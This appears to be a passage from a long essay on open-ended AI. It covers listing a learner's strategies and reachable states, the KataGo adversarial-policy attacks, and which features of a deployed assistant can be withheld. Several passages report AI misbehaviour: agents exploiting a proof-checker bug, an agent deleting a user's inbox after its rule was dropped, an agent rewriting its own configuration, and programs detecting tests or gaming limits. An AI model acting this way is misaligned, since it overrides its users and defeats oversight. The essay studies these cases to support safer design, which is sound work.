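The Riemann proof also shows a problem with requiring superhuman AI to be open-ended for human observers. Hughes and colleagues' definition requires artifacts that the observer can learn from, and people can't yet learn much from this one. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others and proves none of them outright. A shorter Lean proof of 76,000 lines followed within days, so the proof may become easier to learn from. But if AI kept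 producing proofs faster than people could understand them, it would become too capable to be open-ended for us. Hughes and colleagues recognise this and treat it as a reason to build systems that people can follow. On this view, learnability is a condition for useful and safe AI, and a superhuman AI could fail to meet it.

### Fixed rules and endless combinations

| System | Who posed the problem | What it combines | What checks the result |
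|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | people | pieces of program | a scoring program, in every round |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | people | changes to its own code | coding tests, in every round |
| Claude on 3-SAT | people | steps of an argument | Lean |
| Claude and Alpöge on the Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann | steps of an argument | Lean |

None of these systems needed an environment whose rules kept changing. The rules of logic are as fixed as the rules of Go, but a proof has no maximum length, while a Go board has only 361 points. Each theorem can also become a component of later proofs. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) argues that a finite set of basic operations, with rules for combining them, can yield an unbounded space of solutions. The insatiable bandit also depended on combining components, although the values of theorems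 don't simply add up the way the profits of products do.

Mathematics also lets an AI create vocabulary without changing the rules. Cao and Yang place theorem provers with automatic checkers on their second-lowest level because the formal language is fixed. But anyone can define a new object in Lean and prove theorems about it, so a fixed language doesn't imply a fixed set of concepts. It is too early to tell whether the Riemann proof contains a concept that mathematicians will keep using.

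An automatic checker can test whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Here, people made that judgement by choosing famous problems. A system that had to keep choosing its own problems indefinitely would face the verifier gap even with a perfect proof checker.

An imperfect checker accepts more mistakes per discovery as discoveries become rarer. Suppose a checker accepts every valid result and one in 1,000 invalid candidates. If one candidate in 100 is a new valid result, the checker accepts about ten discoveries for each mistake. If only one candidate in 100,000 is, it accepts about 100 mistakes for each discovery. Avestimehr and colleagues call this a contamination trap.

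AI agents may also find the checker's faults themselves. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. Rubinstein guarded against such bugs by running the Riemann proof through both Lean's own checker and a second, independently written one, and neither found an error.

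### Training, system or environment

The claim that superhuman AI requires open-endedness could refer to the AI's training, the AI in use, or the setting in which people use it. An AI's training could be open-ended even if its use is not, just as a bus driver may learn to drive by exploring dozens of cities and then spend her career on one route.

Hughes and colleagues' argument is strongest when applied to training. Their examples fit this reading, since they judge AlphaGo and AdA by how each changed during training. An AI that learns from experience it helps to create can learn things nobody had written down. A long-lasting source of novelty in training is therefore likely to be useful, and perhaps necessary in practice, but the argument does not require it to be endless.

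Whether the AI must keep inventing after training depends on its job. Developers could stop training a Go program, and its final version would still beat every human. A research AI has to produce things that were not in its training data, but it can do this without further training. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, improved by changing only the code around a fixed language model.

An AI can be superhuman even if people use it in a setting that isn't open-ended. A train-scheduling tool could outperform every human scheduler on a fixed network with a fixed set of permitted changes, though its training may have been full of novelty. But if a developer wants an AI to produce new mathematics, the AI needs a setting where it can combine many steps and keep the results.

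## When can a learner's possible strategies be listed in advance?

A train-scheduling tool with a fixed network and a fixed set of permitted changes seems to have options that an engineer could list before switching it on. She could try to list the sequences of actions the tool might take, the strategies it might follow, or the kinds of outcome it might cause, but these lists differ greatly in length.

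### Counting sequences, strategies and outcomes

A learner that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible action sequences. A computer that printed a billion of them per second would take about 3,000 years to list them all.

A strategy specifies one action for each situation. With 4 actions and 10 situations, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 strategies, few enough for a computer to test each one. With 100 situations, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, which is far too many to test.

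These figures assume that the learner has no memory. Suppose a commuter chooses between a tunnel and a bridge each day, and the weather is either wet or dry. If she considers only today's weather, she has four strategies. If she can consider all the weather since she started, then over 20 days she may face any of 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,150 weather histories. A strategy assigns a route to each history, so there are 2^2,097,150 strategies, a number with more than 600,000 digits. But she makes only 20 choices, so there are about a million possible sequences of routes. If she can also toss coins to choose her route, the number of strategies becomes infinite, but the possible sequences stay the same.

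The list of outcomes can be shorter still. A thermostat that distinguishes 100 temperatures, and can only heat or not heat at each one, has 2¹⁰⁰ strategies, or about 10³⁰. An engineer can calculate how cold the house gets if the heater never runs and how hot it gets if the heater never stops. As long as extra heat never makes the house colder, all 10³⁰ strategies keep it between those two temperatures. But these two calculations cover only temperature, so they would miss other outcomes, such as a boiler that might break if the thermostat switched it on and off every second.

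### What it takes to solve a game

Board games are good test cases because their rules are complete. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 positions and 255,168 possible games, but far more strategies. A strategy for the first player must include an opening move and an answer to each of the eight possible replies, with seven squares to choose from each time. That gives 9 × 7⁸, or about 52 million, ways to plan the first player's first two moves alone.

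A computer can solve the game without listing any of these plans. It labels every finished board as a win, a loss or a draw, then works backwards one move at a time to the empty board. This gives a *strong* solution, which is the outcome of perfect play from every position. A *weak* solution gives the outcome from the starting position only, with a strategy that achieves it.

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) reports a weak solution, begun in 1989, which shows that the game is a draw with perfect play. The researchers worked backwards to find the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forwards from the start of the game until they reached those positions. The forward search covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million, because proving that a player can force a result requires only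 one good move for that player at each turn, along with every possible reply.

Because of this shortcut, the proof covers every strategy the opponent could use but only one for the player. A program that follows that strategy will never lose, but a safety engineer can infer little from the proof about a learner that is free to play differently.

*Othello is Solved* (2023) reports a weak solution of Othello, a larger game. Go is much larger still. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) calculates the exact number of legal positions on the standard board, and *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go* (American Go E-Journal, 2016) puts the number of possible games above a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

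| Game | Positions | What researchers have established |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 5,478 | the result from every position |
| Go, 5-by-5 board | about 4 × 10¹¹ | the result from the empty board |
| Checkers | about 5 × 10²⁰ | a strategy that never loses, and the result from every position with up to ten pieces |
| Othello | roughly 10²⁸ | a strategy that never loses |
| Go, 19-by-19 board | about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | neither the result nor a perfect strategy |

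By 2009, programs had solved most rectangular Go boards of up to 30 points, according to *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026), compared with 361 points on the standard board. Nobody released the code or proof data for those solutions, so checking one under a different rule about repeated positions meant solving the board again. An engineer who changes one rule of a deployed system may also have to repeat the whole analysis.

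### Winning strategies that nobody had listed

KataGo, a freely available Go program that learned by self-play, is far stronger than any person in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player beat it two games to one, but only after receiving a two-stone handicap, according to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (Guancha, 2026).

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo by having it play against a frozen copy. The program could find out what KataGo's network would do in any position but couldn't see the numbers inside the network.

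A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker first learned to get KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. After training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo had used, the attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

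They trained a new attacker against the patched version, and it learned a different strategy, which is to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The new attacker won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo made 4,096 look-ahead steps per move, which is more than it needs to beat the best humans. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

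The attacker loses to amateurs, but people can learn the strategy it uses against KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo bot, according to the project's *Human games* page. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, so the results form a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues found few cycles among the strongest strategies in real games. Either Go is an exception, or KataGo is further from perfect play than its record against people suggests.

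Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already begun starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. For the second, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender in alternation for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program around a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer.

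| Defender | Look-ahead steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same, against a new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
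| Same, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

In the trick without a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then forbids the recapture it needs. Most of the other attacks were variations on the ring. People easily recognise these variations, but the defended networks did not generalise from one to the next.

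The defences almost always beat the attacks they had trained on, and new attacks became harder to find. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games when KataGo made 4,096 look-ahead steps. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure. But in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Quality-diversity search might reduce the computing needed to find attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses this search to find situations where a program plays badly, without training an attacker.

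Go is finite and its rules are completely specified, so a full list of strategies exists in principle. But neither self-play nor three years of public use had exposed the ring attack. A program's record, however long, can't substitute for the list. No attack added to the ways a game can end, though, so anyone who needed to know only those had a complete list from the start.

### Checking every state a system can reach

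Engineers can often get a guarantee about outcomes without considering strategies at all. *Reachability analysis* computes every state a system can get into, and *model checking* uses such a computation to test whether the system always obeys a given rule. The simplest version has five steps:

1. Define a state so that it includes everything that affects what can happen next.
2. Record the starting state.
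3. From each recorded state, try every action the learner could take and every way the environment could respond. Record any state that is new.
4. Repeat until no new states appear.
5. Check whether any recorded state is forbidden.

Suppose an AI assistant reads medical records and can connect to the internet. The forbidden state is having a record in working memory while connected. The designers let the assistant read a record only when disconnected, and connect only when its working memory is empty. It may clear its memory or disconnect at any time.

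There are 2 × 2 = 4 states. From the start (empty, disconnected), the assistant can reach two others: holding a record while disconnected, and being connected with an empty memory. From each of those it can only stay there or return to the start. The search therefore ends with three states recorded, and the forbidden state, holding a record while connected, is not among them. The assistant can run forever, so it has infinitely many action sequences, but none of them breaks the rule.

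Now the designers add a notebook and let the assistant copy its working memory to and from it at any time. The search soon finds a five-step route to the forbidden state that obeys both of the original restrictions. The assistant reads a record, copies it to the notebook, clears its memory, connects, and copies the record back.

This method makes no assumptions about how the assistant chooses its actions, so the result also holds for strategies the assistant has not learned yet. It does assume that the real software behaves like the model, and a flaw in the software can make that assumption false.

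Size is the main practical limit, because each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states. Forty facts give about 10¹² states, and marking each one as visited takes one bit, or 137 gigabytes in total. With 67 facts, the same record would fill about 18 million terabytes. Listing states one by one is therefore practical up to roughly 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ states, around the size of the checkers database. Small cases are quick to solve, and *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) reports solving all 15,765,750 deals of a small card game in 92 minutes on 20 processor cores. For larger games, researchers often use sampling instead. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) checks hand-built players in every position of six small games, but has only statistical evidence for two games on standard boards.

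Some programs use one formula to describe many states at once, such as all those in which a certain valve is closed. By the early 1990s, engineers had applied this method to some circuit designs with more than 10²⁰ states, but it works well only when the states follow a regular pattern. Many tools also translate part of the problem into 3-SAT. The faster 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 could eventually let these tools handle larger problems, although a speedup on enormous problems may not help at practical sizes.

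Another approach is to check a simpler system that can do everything the real one can, and possibly more. If the simpler system never reaches a forbidden state, neither does the real one. The two thermostat calculations work this way. This approach can produce false alarms, because the simpler system may reach a forbidden state that the real one can't.

### When the environment can run any program

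If a learner can write and run programs with unlimited memory, the search for new states may never end. A result Alan Turing proved in 1936 means that no other method can replace this search in every case.

The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had a checker that always answered this correctly. She could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and asks the checker whether that program stops when given its own text. Contrary runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever the checker answers, so a checker that is always correct can't exist.

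The same argument applies to harmful actions. If we add a final line that deletes everything to a program that never deletes files, the new program deletes files if and only if the original one stops. Anyone who could always predict the deletion could therefore solve the halting problem. *Rice's theorem* extends this result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

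Real computers have limited memory, so in principle the five-step search would always finish. But one gigabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, too many to search in practice. With a limit on running time, an engineer can run a single program and see what it does, but this doesn't produce a list of everything a learner might write. There are about 10¹⁹⁸ possible texts of only 100 keyboard characters.

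These theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but it can still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. An engineer could guarantee that no program she runs will delete files by refusing any that comes without a machine-checked proof of this, though she would also reject some harmless programs. AI systems that can write such proofs should make this easier.

This kind of unpredictability is also connected to open-endedness, because the theorem of Hernández-Orozco and colleagues implies that no system meeting their demanding definition is fully predictable.

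### Computers that nobody meant to build

Withholding a programming language from the learner may not be enough to avoid these problems. The makers of the card game *Magic: The Gathering* designed its more than 20,000 cards for magical combat, but *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) proved that a two-player game can carry out any computation.

They built a *Turing machine*, a simple device that can run any program given enough time and storage. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a table of rules for what to write and which way to move. In the card version, creatures form the tape. A creature's type stands for a symbol, and its strength shows how far it is from the head.

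One card weakens every creature by two points, which kills only the creature at the head. Another card normally creates a zombie whenever a cleric dies. Players can use further cards to change the creature types in its text, so that each copy becomes one line of the rule table, in the form "when this type dies, create that type". The new creature is the symbol the machine writes, and its colour determines which way the head moves. Other cards then shift the tape by strengthening the creatures on one side and weakening those on the other.

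A legal 60-card deck in Magic: the Gathering can set up a computation that the game then carries out without either player having any choices to make. The first player wins if the computation stops, and the game is a draw if it runs forever. No general method can predict who will win, even when every remaining move is forced. By Rice's theorem, there is also no general method for telling whether two strategies are equivalent. *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020) extends the construction by letting the players choose numbers during the game, which makes the problem even harder.

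The construction shows that reading each rule separately is a poor way to judge what a set of rules can do. It needs a very unusual arrangement of cards and a number of creatures that can grow without limit, so it doesn't mean that ordinary games of *Magic* are unpredictable in this way. Churchill published a four-player version in 2012, but it failed if players declined to use certain optional abilities, a weakness that wasn't removed until 2019.

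A similar result holds for Riftbound, a card game released in 2025 with just under 1,000 cards, so the result for *Magic* is not just a product of its larger card pool. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (Dalaklis and Fields, 2026) proves that no general method can tell whether a given strategy will win within a single turn. Its construction is less strict than the one for *Magic*, because the player must choose to follow the strategy and the opponent must not interfere.

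Both games have storage that can grow, effects that depend on what is stored, and no limit on repetition. A language model that can keep rereading and rewriting a file of unlimited length has all three, even without a tool for running code.

### What each restriction makes it possible to list

| Restriction | Strategies | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten situations, four actions, no memory | complete list | complete list, if the environment is simple enough to test each strategy |
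| Known rules, up to about 10¹³ states | usually too many to list | complete list of reachable states |
| Known rules, too many states to search, as in Go | too many to list | only a bound, from the rules or a simpler model |
| Any computation, but only a few possible outputs | no useful list | a bound on what comes out |
| Few actions, but unlimited steps and storage | no list | no general method |
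| Free use of programs, the internet and people | no list | no list |

Restricting the number of actions limits a learner's strategies much less than it seems to, because actions can be combined into long sequences. A person can type any program on a keyboard with about a hundred keys. A choice among ten actions carries at most log 10 nats of information, but that limit applies only to a single choice. A theorem prover can produce endless results through a very small interface.

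Restricting the output is more effective, and it works even when nobody can predict the computation behind it. Suppose a learner may run any program on a sealed computer, after which a valve opens or stays shut. An engineer can't always predict which will happen, but she can make sure that both outcomes are acceptable. The guarantee weakens if the learner sets the valve repeatedly, because 20 settings allow about a million sequences, and some sequences might do damage that no single setting could. If an operator treats the valve's movements as advice, the list of outcomes must also include whatever the operator might do in response.

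## Which novelty-generating features can be withheld from a deployed system, and at what cost?

A system with free use of programs, the internet and people can do more than anyone could list, so a developer who wants a complete list of what the system can do has to withhold something. Suppose an airline uses a language model to rebook passengers from cancelled flights. The airline could let this assistant learn on the job, keep notes, negotiate with hotels' AI agents, write its own software, set itself new tasks, run day and night, and browse the web. Each of these features has some link to novelty, and the airline could deploy the assistant without any of them.

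### Seven features

| Feature | How to withhold it | Evidence that this reduces novelty | Novelty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued learning | freeze the model | weak, since systems built on frozen models have kept producing new things | new responses to new inputs |
| Memory it can reread | wipe it after each task | one experiment with language models, small effect on novelty scores | anything within one task |
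| Other adapting agents | run it alone or with partners that don't change | good, from Avida | people adapt too |
| Tools that combine things or run code | supply a few tools made for the job | mostly theorems | long sequences of simple actions |
| Self-set or generated tasks | let only people set tasks | progress stopped in training when tasks ran out | subgoals of a broad task |
| Unlimited running time | cap steps, hours and spending | some strategies appeared only late in long runs | quick discoveries |
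| Outside data | block the web, or supply a fixed copy | mostly arguments | what it learned in training, and what users tell it |

Most of the experiments behind this table removed a feature while a population was evolving or a learner was training, so they are weaker evidence about a finished model, which already has strategies it can use.

### Learning and memory

A developer can stop a language model from learning by freezing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A frozen model in fixed software has only one strategy in the sense of Sigaud and colleagues, because a strategy specifies how to respond to every possible history of observations. But an airline that deploys the model as an assistant can't tell from that strategy what it will say to a passenger travelling with a cello.

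A system with a frozen model can still produce new output, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. The main benefit of freezing is that test results stay relevant for longer. Sheth and colleagues define the risk of a future artifact as the harm an observer expects from it, given everything the system has produced so far. In a system that keeps changing, today's artifacts may carry an acceptable risk while later ones exceed it. With a frozen model, an engineer knows that next month's assistant is the one she tested, although passengers may bring it new problems. The drawback is that a frozen model keeps its faults. A frozen KataGo would keep losing to the ring attack until its developers replaced it.

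The airline could also wipe the assistant's notes after each passenger. When the agents in *TerraLingua* could not see existing notes, each wrote less, but they never stopped writing, and their populations lasted so long that their total output was very high. These agents showed the least altruism and the most aggression of any version, so withholding a shared record may make agents worse at cooperating.

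Cutting memory can also delete a safety rule. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent built with OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI assistants. The agent had been told to ask before acting on its user's email, but when its working memory filled up, the software that condenses this memory dropped the instruction. The agent then began deleting the inbox, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and no one noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

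These incidents suggest treating rules and notes differently. The airline could keep its rules in a file that the assistant always sees and can't edit, and wipe everything else. It would also have to look for places that can serve as memory by accident, such as booking comments that the assistant can write and then read the next day.

### Other agents

The evidence that withholding a feature reduces novelty is strongest for other adapting agents. In Avida, parasites drove their hosts to evolve harder functions, but the effect was smaller when the parasites had stopped evolving. A developer who can't remove other agents might therefore still reduce novelty by choosing ones that don't adapt. For example, the airline's assistant could book hotel rooms through an ordinary reservation form instead of negotiating with a hotel's learning agent.

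Isolation also stops strategies from spreading the way cheating spread in Vaid's experiments. But the airline can't isolate the assistant from its passengers. If one of them finds a sad story that reliably gets an upgrade, others will copy it, and the assistant will face situations that its developers never tested.

### Tools and outside data

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, which can edit files, type commands and use the internet, from domain-specific agents, which have only the tools their task requires. An airline's assistant might only be able to look up flights, move a passenger to another flight and issue a voucher. If the voucher tool can issue each passenger only one voucher, worth no more than £100, a cancelled flight with 200 passengers can cost the airline at most £20,000 in vouchers, whatever strategy the assistant follows,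 including any nobody has thought of.

The limit has to be in the tool, because a model may not follow a limit that appears only in its instructions. *OffTopicEval* (2025) describes a test of 12 open-weight models whose instructions specified which requests to refuse and included examples of good refusals. Its subtitle summarizes the result as "When Large Language Models Enter the Wrong Chat, Almost Always!" Today's models may do better, but withholding a tool prevents its misuse even if the model ignores its instructions.

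The argument that fewer tools mean less novelty is mostly theoretical. Zhu and Van Roy's fixed-cap theorem limits the useful information in each choice, but not what a sequence of choices can do. Simple effects can combine to perform any computation, as they do in *Magic*, so an assistant that can keep writing and rereading long comments may not need a tool for running code.

If Hughes and colleagues are right about fixed data, an assistant cut off from the web would eventually run out of novelty, but only for an observer who had learned everything in its training data. The airline's staff haven't learned all of that, so the assistant could keep surprising them for years. It would also be useless in a snowstorm if it didn't know which airports had closed. A compromise would be a live feed with only a few fixed fields, such as flight number, departure time and number of free seats. The values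 would change every minute, but the feed couldn't deliver a new idea or a stranger's instructions.

### Tasks and time

An AI that sets its own tasks can keep finding new things to do, as Voyager does in Minecraft. The experiments on removing this feature come from training, where learners in Avida and SimWorld Studio stalled without new or harder tasks.

Preventing a system from setting its own tasks may sacrifice less than it seems to, since people chose the problems behind AI's recent mathematical discoveries. But a system given a broad task still has to choose its own subgoals. If the airline asks its assistant to reduce complaints, one subgoal might be to make the complaints form harder to find. An instruction to offer each passenger the earliest flight with a free seat leaves the assistant much less to decide.

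Limiting running time can rule out strategies that take a long time to find. In hide-and-seek, for example, the seekers learned to ride on boxes only after hundreds of millions of games. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) gives a separate reason to limit how long deployed agents run. It reports that some agents first refused or urged caution but carried out the unsafe action after repeated steps, and that others kept acting after they had finished the job. At least one of the models stayed consistent, so these faults aren't inevitable. The paper recommends explicit stopping conditions and safety checks that don't depend on the agent.

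A limit has to measure what it is meant to restrict. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving them. Researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, to prevent runaway computation, but GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time.

A withheld feature can also return through a combination of permitted ones. If the assistant may take only 100 steps per session but can save its notes and schedule another session, it has no limit on total steps. Wiping the notes between sessions would restore the limit in practice, since each session would start from nothing. A developer who tests each restriction separately could miss this.

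### What a trained learner brings with it

Withholding all seven features wouldn't undo the learner's training. A hide-and-seek agent that has learned to ride boxes doesn't have to rediscover the trick in a new world with boxes. Similarly, a model that learned to exploit faulty tests in training could look for loopholes in the airline's fare rules on its first day.

A frozen model can also adapt within a session, as AdA did when it used early attempts at a task to work out the rules. If a passenger rejects three offers, the assistant can use those refusals to choose a fourth. Wiping its memory after each session prevents it from using what it learned with the next passenger, but it can still try something new with the current one.

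Testing can reveal part of what a learner brings, but the tests have to resemble deployment. Lehman and colleagues recount how Charles Ofria tried to stop Avida's programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed flat for a while and then rose, because the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs.

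Ofria then used the same mix of inputs in the test as in the main world. Speeds kept rising because some programs now randomized whether they performed the tasks that made them faster. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. Ten independent tests would have let only about one in 1,000 such programs through (1/2¹⁰), but Ofria instead tracked speeds in the main world and removed any program that outpaced its ancestors.

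Developers could also withhold these features during training, so that the system enters deployment with fewer strategies. This would probably make it less capable, just as POET's walkers were less capable when they could not transfer between courses.

### The environment as specified and as built

Reachability analysis can show that a learner will never reach a forbidden state, but only in the engineer's description of the environment. The real environment may permit more than the description does, and three of the 32 stories that Lehman and colleagues collected show how this can happen.

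In one experiment, researchers used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on and around a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting that the arm could only push the box around. The search found a way to hit the box so that it forced the gripper's fingers apart and lodged between them, which let the arm carry it almost anywhere. The researchers had removed the action of opening the gripper, but the arm could still grip the box.

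In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board. One evolved program won many games by placing a mark extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copies of the board to include the mark, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. The rules allowed the move and listed every result, but they didn't cover the opponents' computers.

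In the third story, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. The circuit performed worse when he disabled components that weren't connected to the main circuit, apparently because it relied on electromagnetic effects between components that a wiring diagram would show as separate. It also worked only at the temperature of his laboratory.

Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking stories from 90 submissions, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such events happen. It does show that they can happen in small systems with no knowledge of the world, whereas a language model already contains a good deal of information about how software fails. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had left their test environments.

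*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) suggests a way to study this gap with few resources. Researchers would train a learner in a rough simulation, then move it to a more accurate one that stands in for the real world. For instance, they could change some physical constants in POET's obstacle courses and see which walkers fall over. This would reveal strategies that depend on errors in the rough simulation, but would miss anything that both simulations leave out, such as an opponent's memory.

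### Limiting the search itself

A developer may want a system to keep inventing while avoiding certain results. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark called *selective discovery* to test this. It uses a version of MAP-Elites that evolves pictures, with a cell for each kind of object. The researcher lists wanted and forbidden kinds, and the program has to produce excellent examples of every wanted kind without ever producing a good example of a forbidden one. In a simpler version, novelty search has to find as many new robot behaviours as it can without ever testing one that hits a wall.

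The word "ever" makes this very demanding, because the program has to recognise a bad candidate before trying it. Suppose a search proposes 250,000 robots, one in ten would hit a wall, and a predictor catches 99.9% of those. The search will still test 25 robots that crash. A stricter predictor would let fewer through but would also reject more harmless robots, some of which might be stepping stones. The benchmark also requires somebody to write the list of forbidden results, which is a large part of the problem for an open-ended system.

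Sheth and colleagues suggest *constrained exploration*, which keeps a system within a small distance of behaviour that people already know to be safe. Suppose the airline knows that £20 vouchers cause no trouble and lets its assistant try amounts within £5 of any safe one. If only £20 counts as safe, the assistant must stay between £15 and £25 and will soon run out of new amounts to try. If each successful amount also counts as safe, the assistant can reach £100 in 16 steps. The airline would then rely on its judgement at each step, not on the original limit. Distance can also be a poor guide to harm, since changing one digit of an account number can send a refund to a stranger.

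*Complexity budgets*, another of their suggestions, limit how much each artifact may differ from the last. If a model maintains the airline's software, a budget of 50 changed lines a week would give an engineer time to read every change. In a year the model could still change 2,600 lines, perhaps the whole program. Such a budget slows novelty without capping the total, which may be enough if the aim is for people to keep up. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, it helps keep the system learnable.

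Sheth and colleagues also recommend confining high-stakes systems to sandboxes, closed environments where their actions can't affect the outside world, while oversight methods improve. They acknowledge the more sceptical view that open-ended systems are inherently hard to constrain, and that limits may fail or remove the benefits. They reply that they want early safety analysis, not broad restrictions on development. Their reply is a good reason to look for workable limits, but it isn't evidence that any exist.

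### How driverless cars restrict their conditions

Makers of driverless cars already restrict where their systems operate. An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which designers intend a driving system to work. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, gives two examples: a slow shuttle that follows fixed routes through a city among pedestrians and cyclists, and a system that drives only on four-lane divided motorways in dry weather.

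In *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018) sort the conditions that define a system's operating domain into six categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints such as speed, objects on the road, connectivity, environmental conditions, and special zones. They say a system should be able to detect whether it is inside its domain. If it can't continue, it may hand control to a person, stop in its lane or pull off the road. It may also continue at a lower speed or in a smaller domain.

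Restricting a system's domain can greatly reduce the number of conditions to test. Three types of road, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and four speed ranges make 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 144 combinations, and a system that drives only on dry motorways faces 12 of them. But each combination still includes endless arrangements of traffic, and the other drivers continue to adapt. A domain is therefore a list of conditions, which is easier to write than a list of strategies or outcomes. Even so, some conditions have no clear boundaries. Thorn and colleagues give the example of rain, which varies continuously from light to heavy, so somebody has to decide how much rain the domain allows.

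Regulators require more than such a description. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, reports that draft United Nations rules require manufacturers to describe the domain, monitor their systems on the road, report safety problems and learn from them. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the rules in June and that they require continuous monitoring after deployment.

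*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes operational design domains for agents that use language models. These domains cover both what an agent is able to do and what it is permitted to do. For example, a hospital robot might be able to move along a crowded corridor but not be permitted to use it at certain hours. If a plan goes outside the domain, the system cuts the plan back to the permitted part, brings the agent to a safe state or calls a person.

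The idea is harder to apply to an office assistant than to a car, because the assistant has to judge from a passenger's words whether a request is within its domain, while a car can measure rain. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) tries to detect out-of-scope requests from the model's internal activity. A safe state is also less obvious for an assistant. A car can usually pull over, but an assistant that stops after cancelling a passenger's old ticket and before issuing a new one leaves her stranded.

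### Fewer strategies, or a better list?

A restriction can make a system less inventive without making it easier to predict. *TerraLingua*'s agents each wrote fewer notes when they couldn't see existing ones, but that doesn't mean a person could have predicted what the notes would contain. To find out whether withholding a feature helps, researchers would have to ask observers to list what they expect the learner to do, then compare the list with what it does.

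None of the removal experiments discussed here did this. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed some related experiments. Researchers could run an open-ended search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random seeds to see how far they drift apart. They could also vary the conditions of a search to find out which ones reliably steer its results. Both would measure predictability, though neither involves asking people for a list.

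Hide-and-seek would be a good place for a direct test. Researchers could show observers the rules, with and without ramps, ask for every strategy they expect, and then train agents in both worlds. Suppose six strategies appear with ramps and three without, and observers had listed four of the six. If they had also listed all three that appeared without ramps, removing the ramps made the game easier to predict. If they had listed only two of the three, their success rate would be the same in both worlds, and the restriction would have removed strategies without improving the observers' predictions. The original researchers informally failed this kind of test, since they didn't expect box riding.

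### What restriction costs

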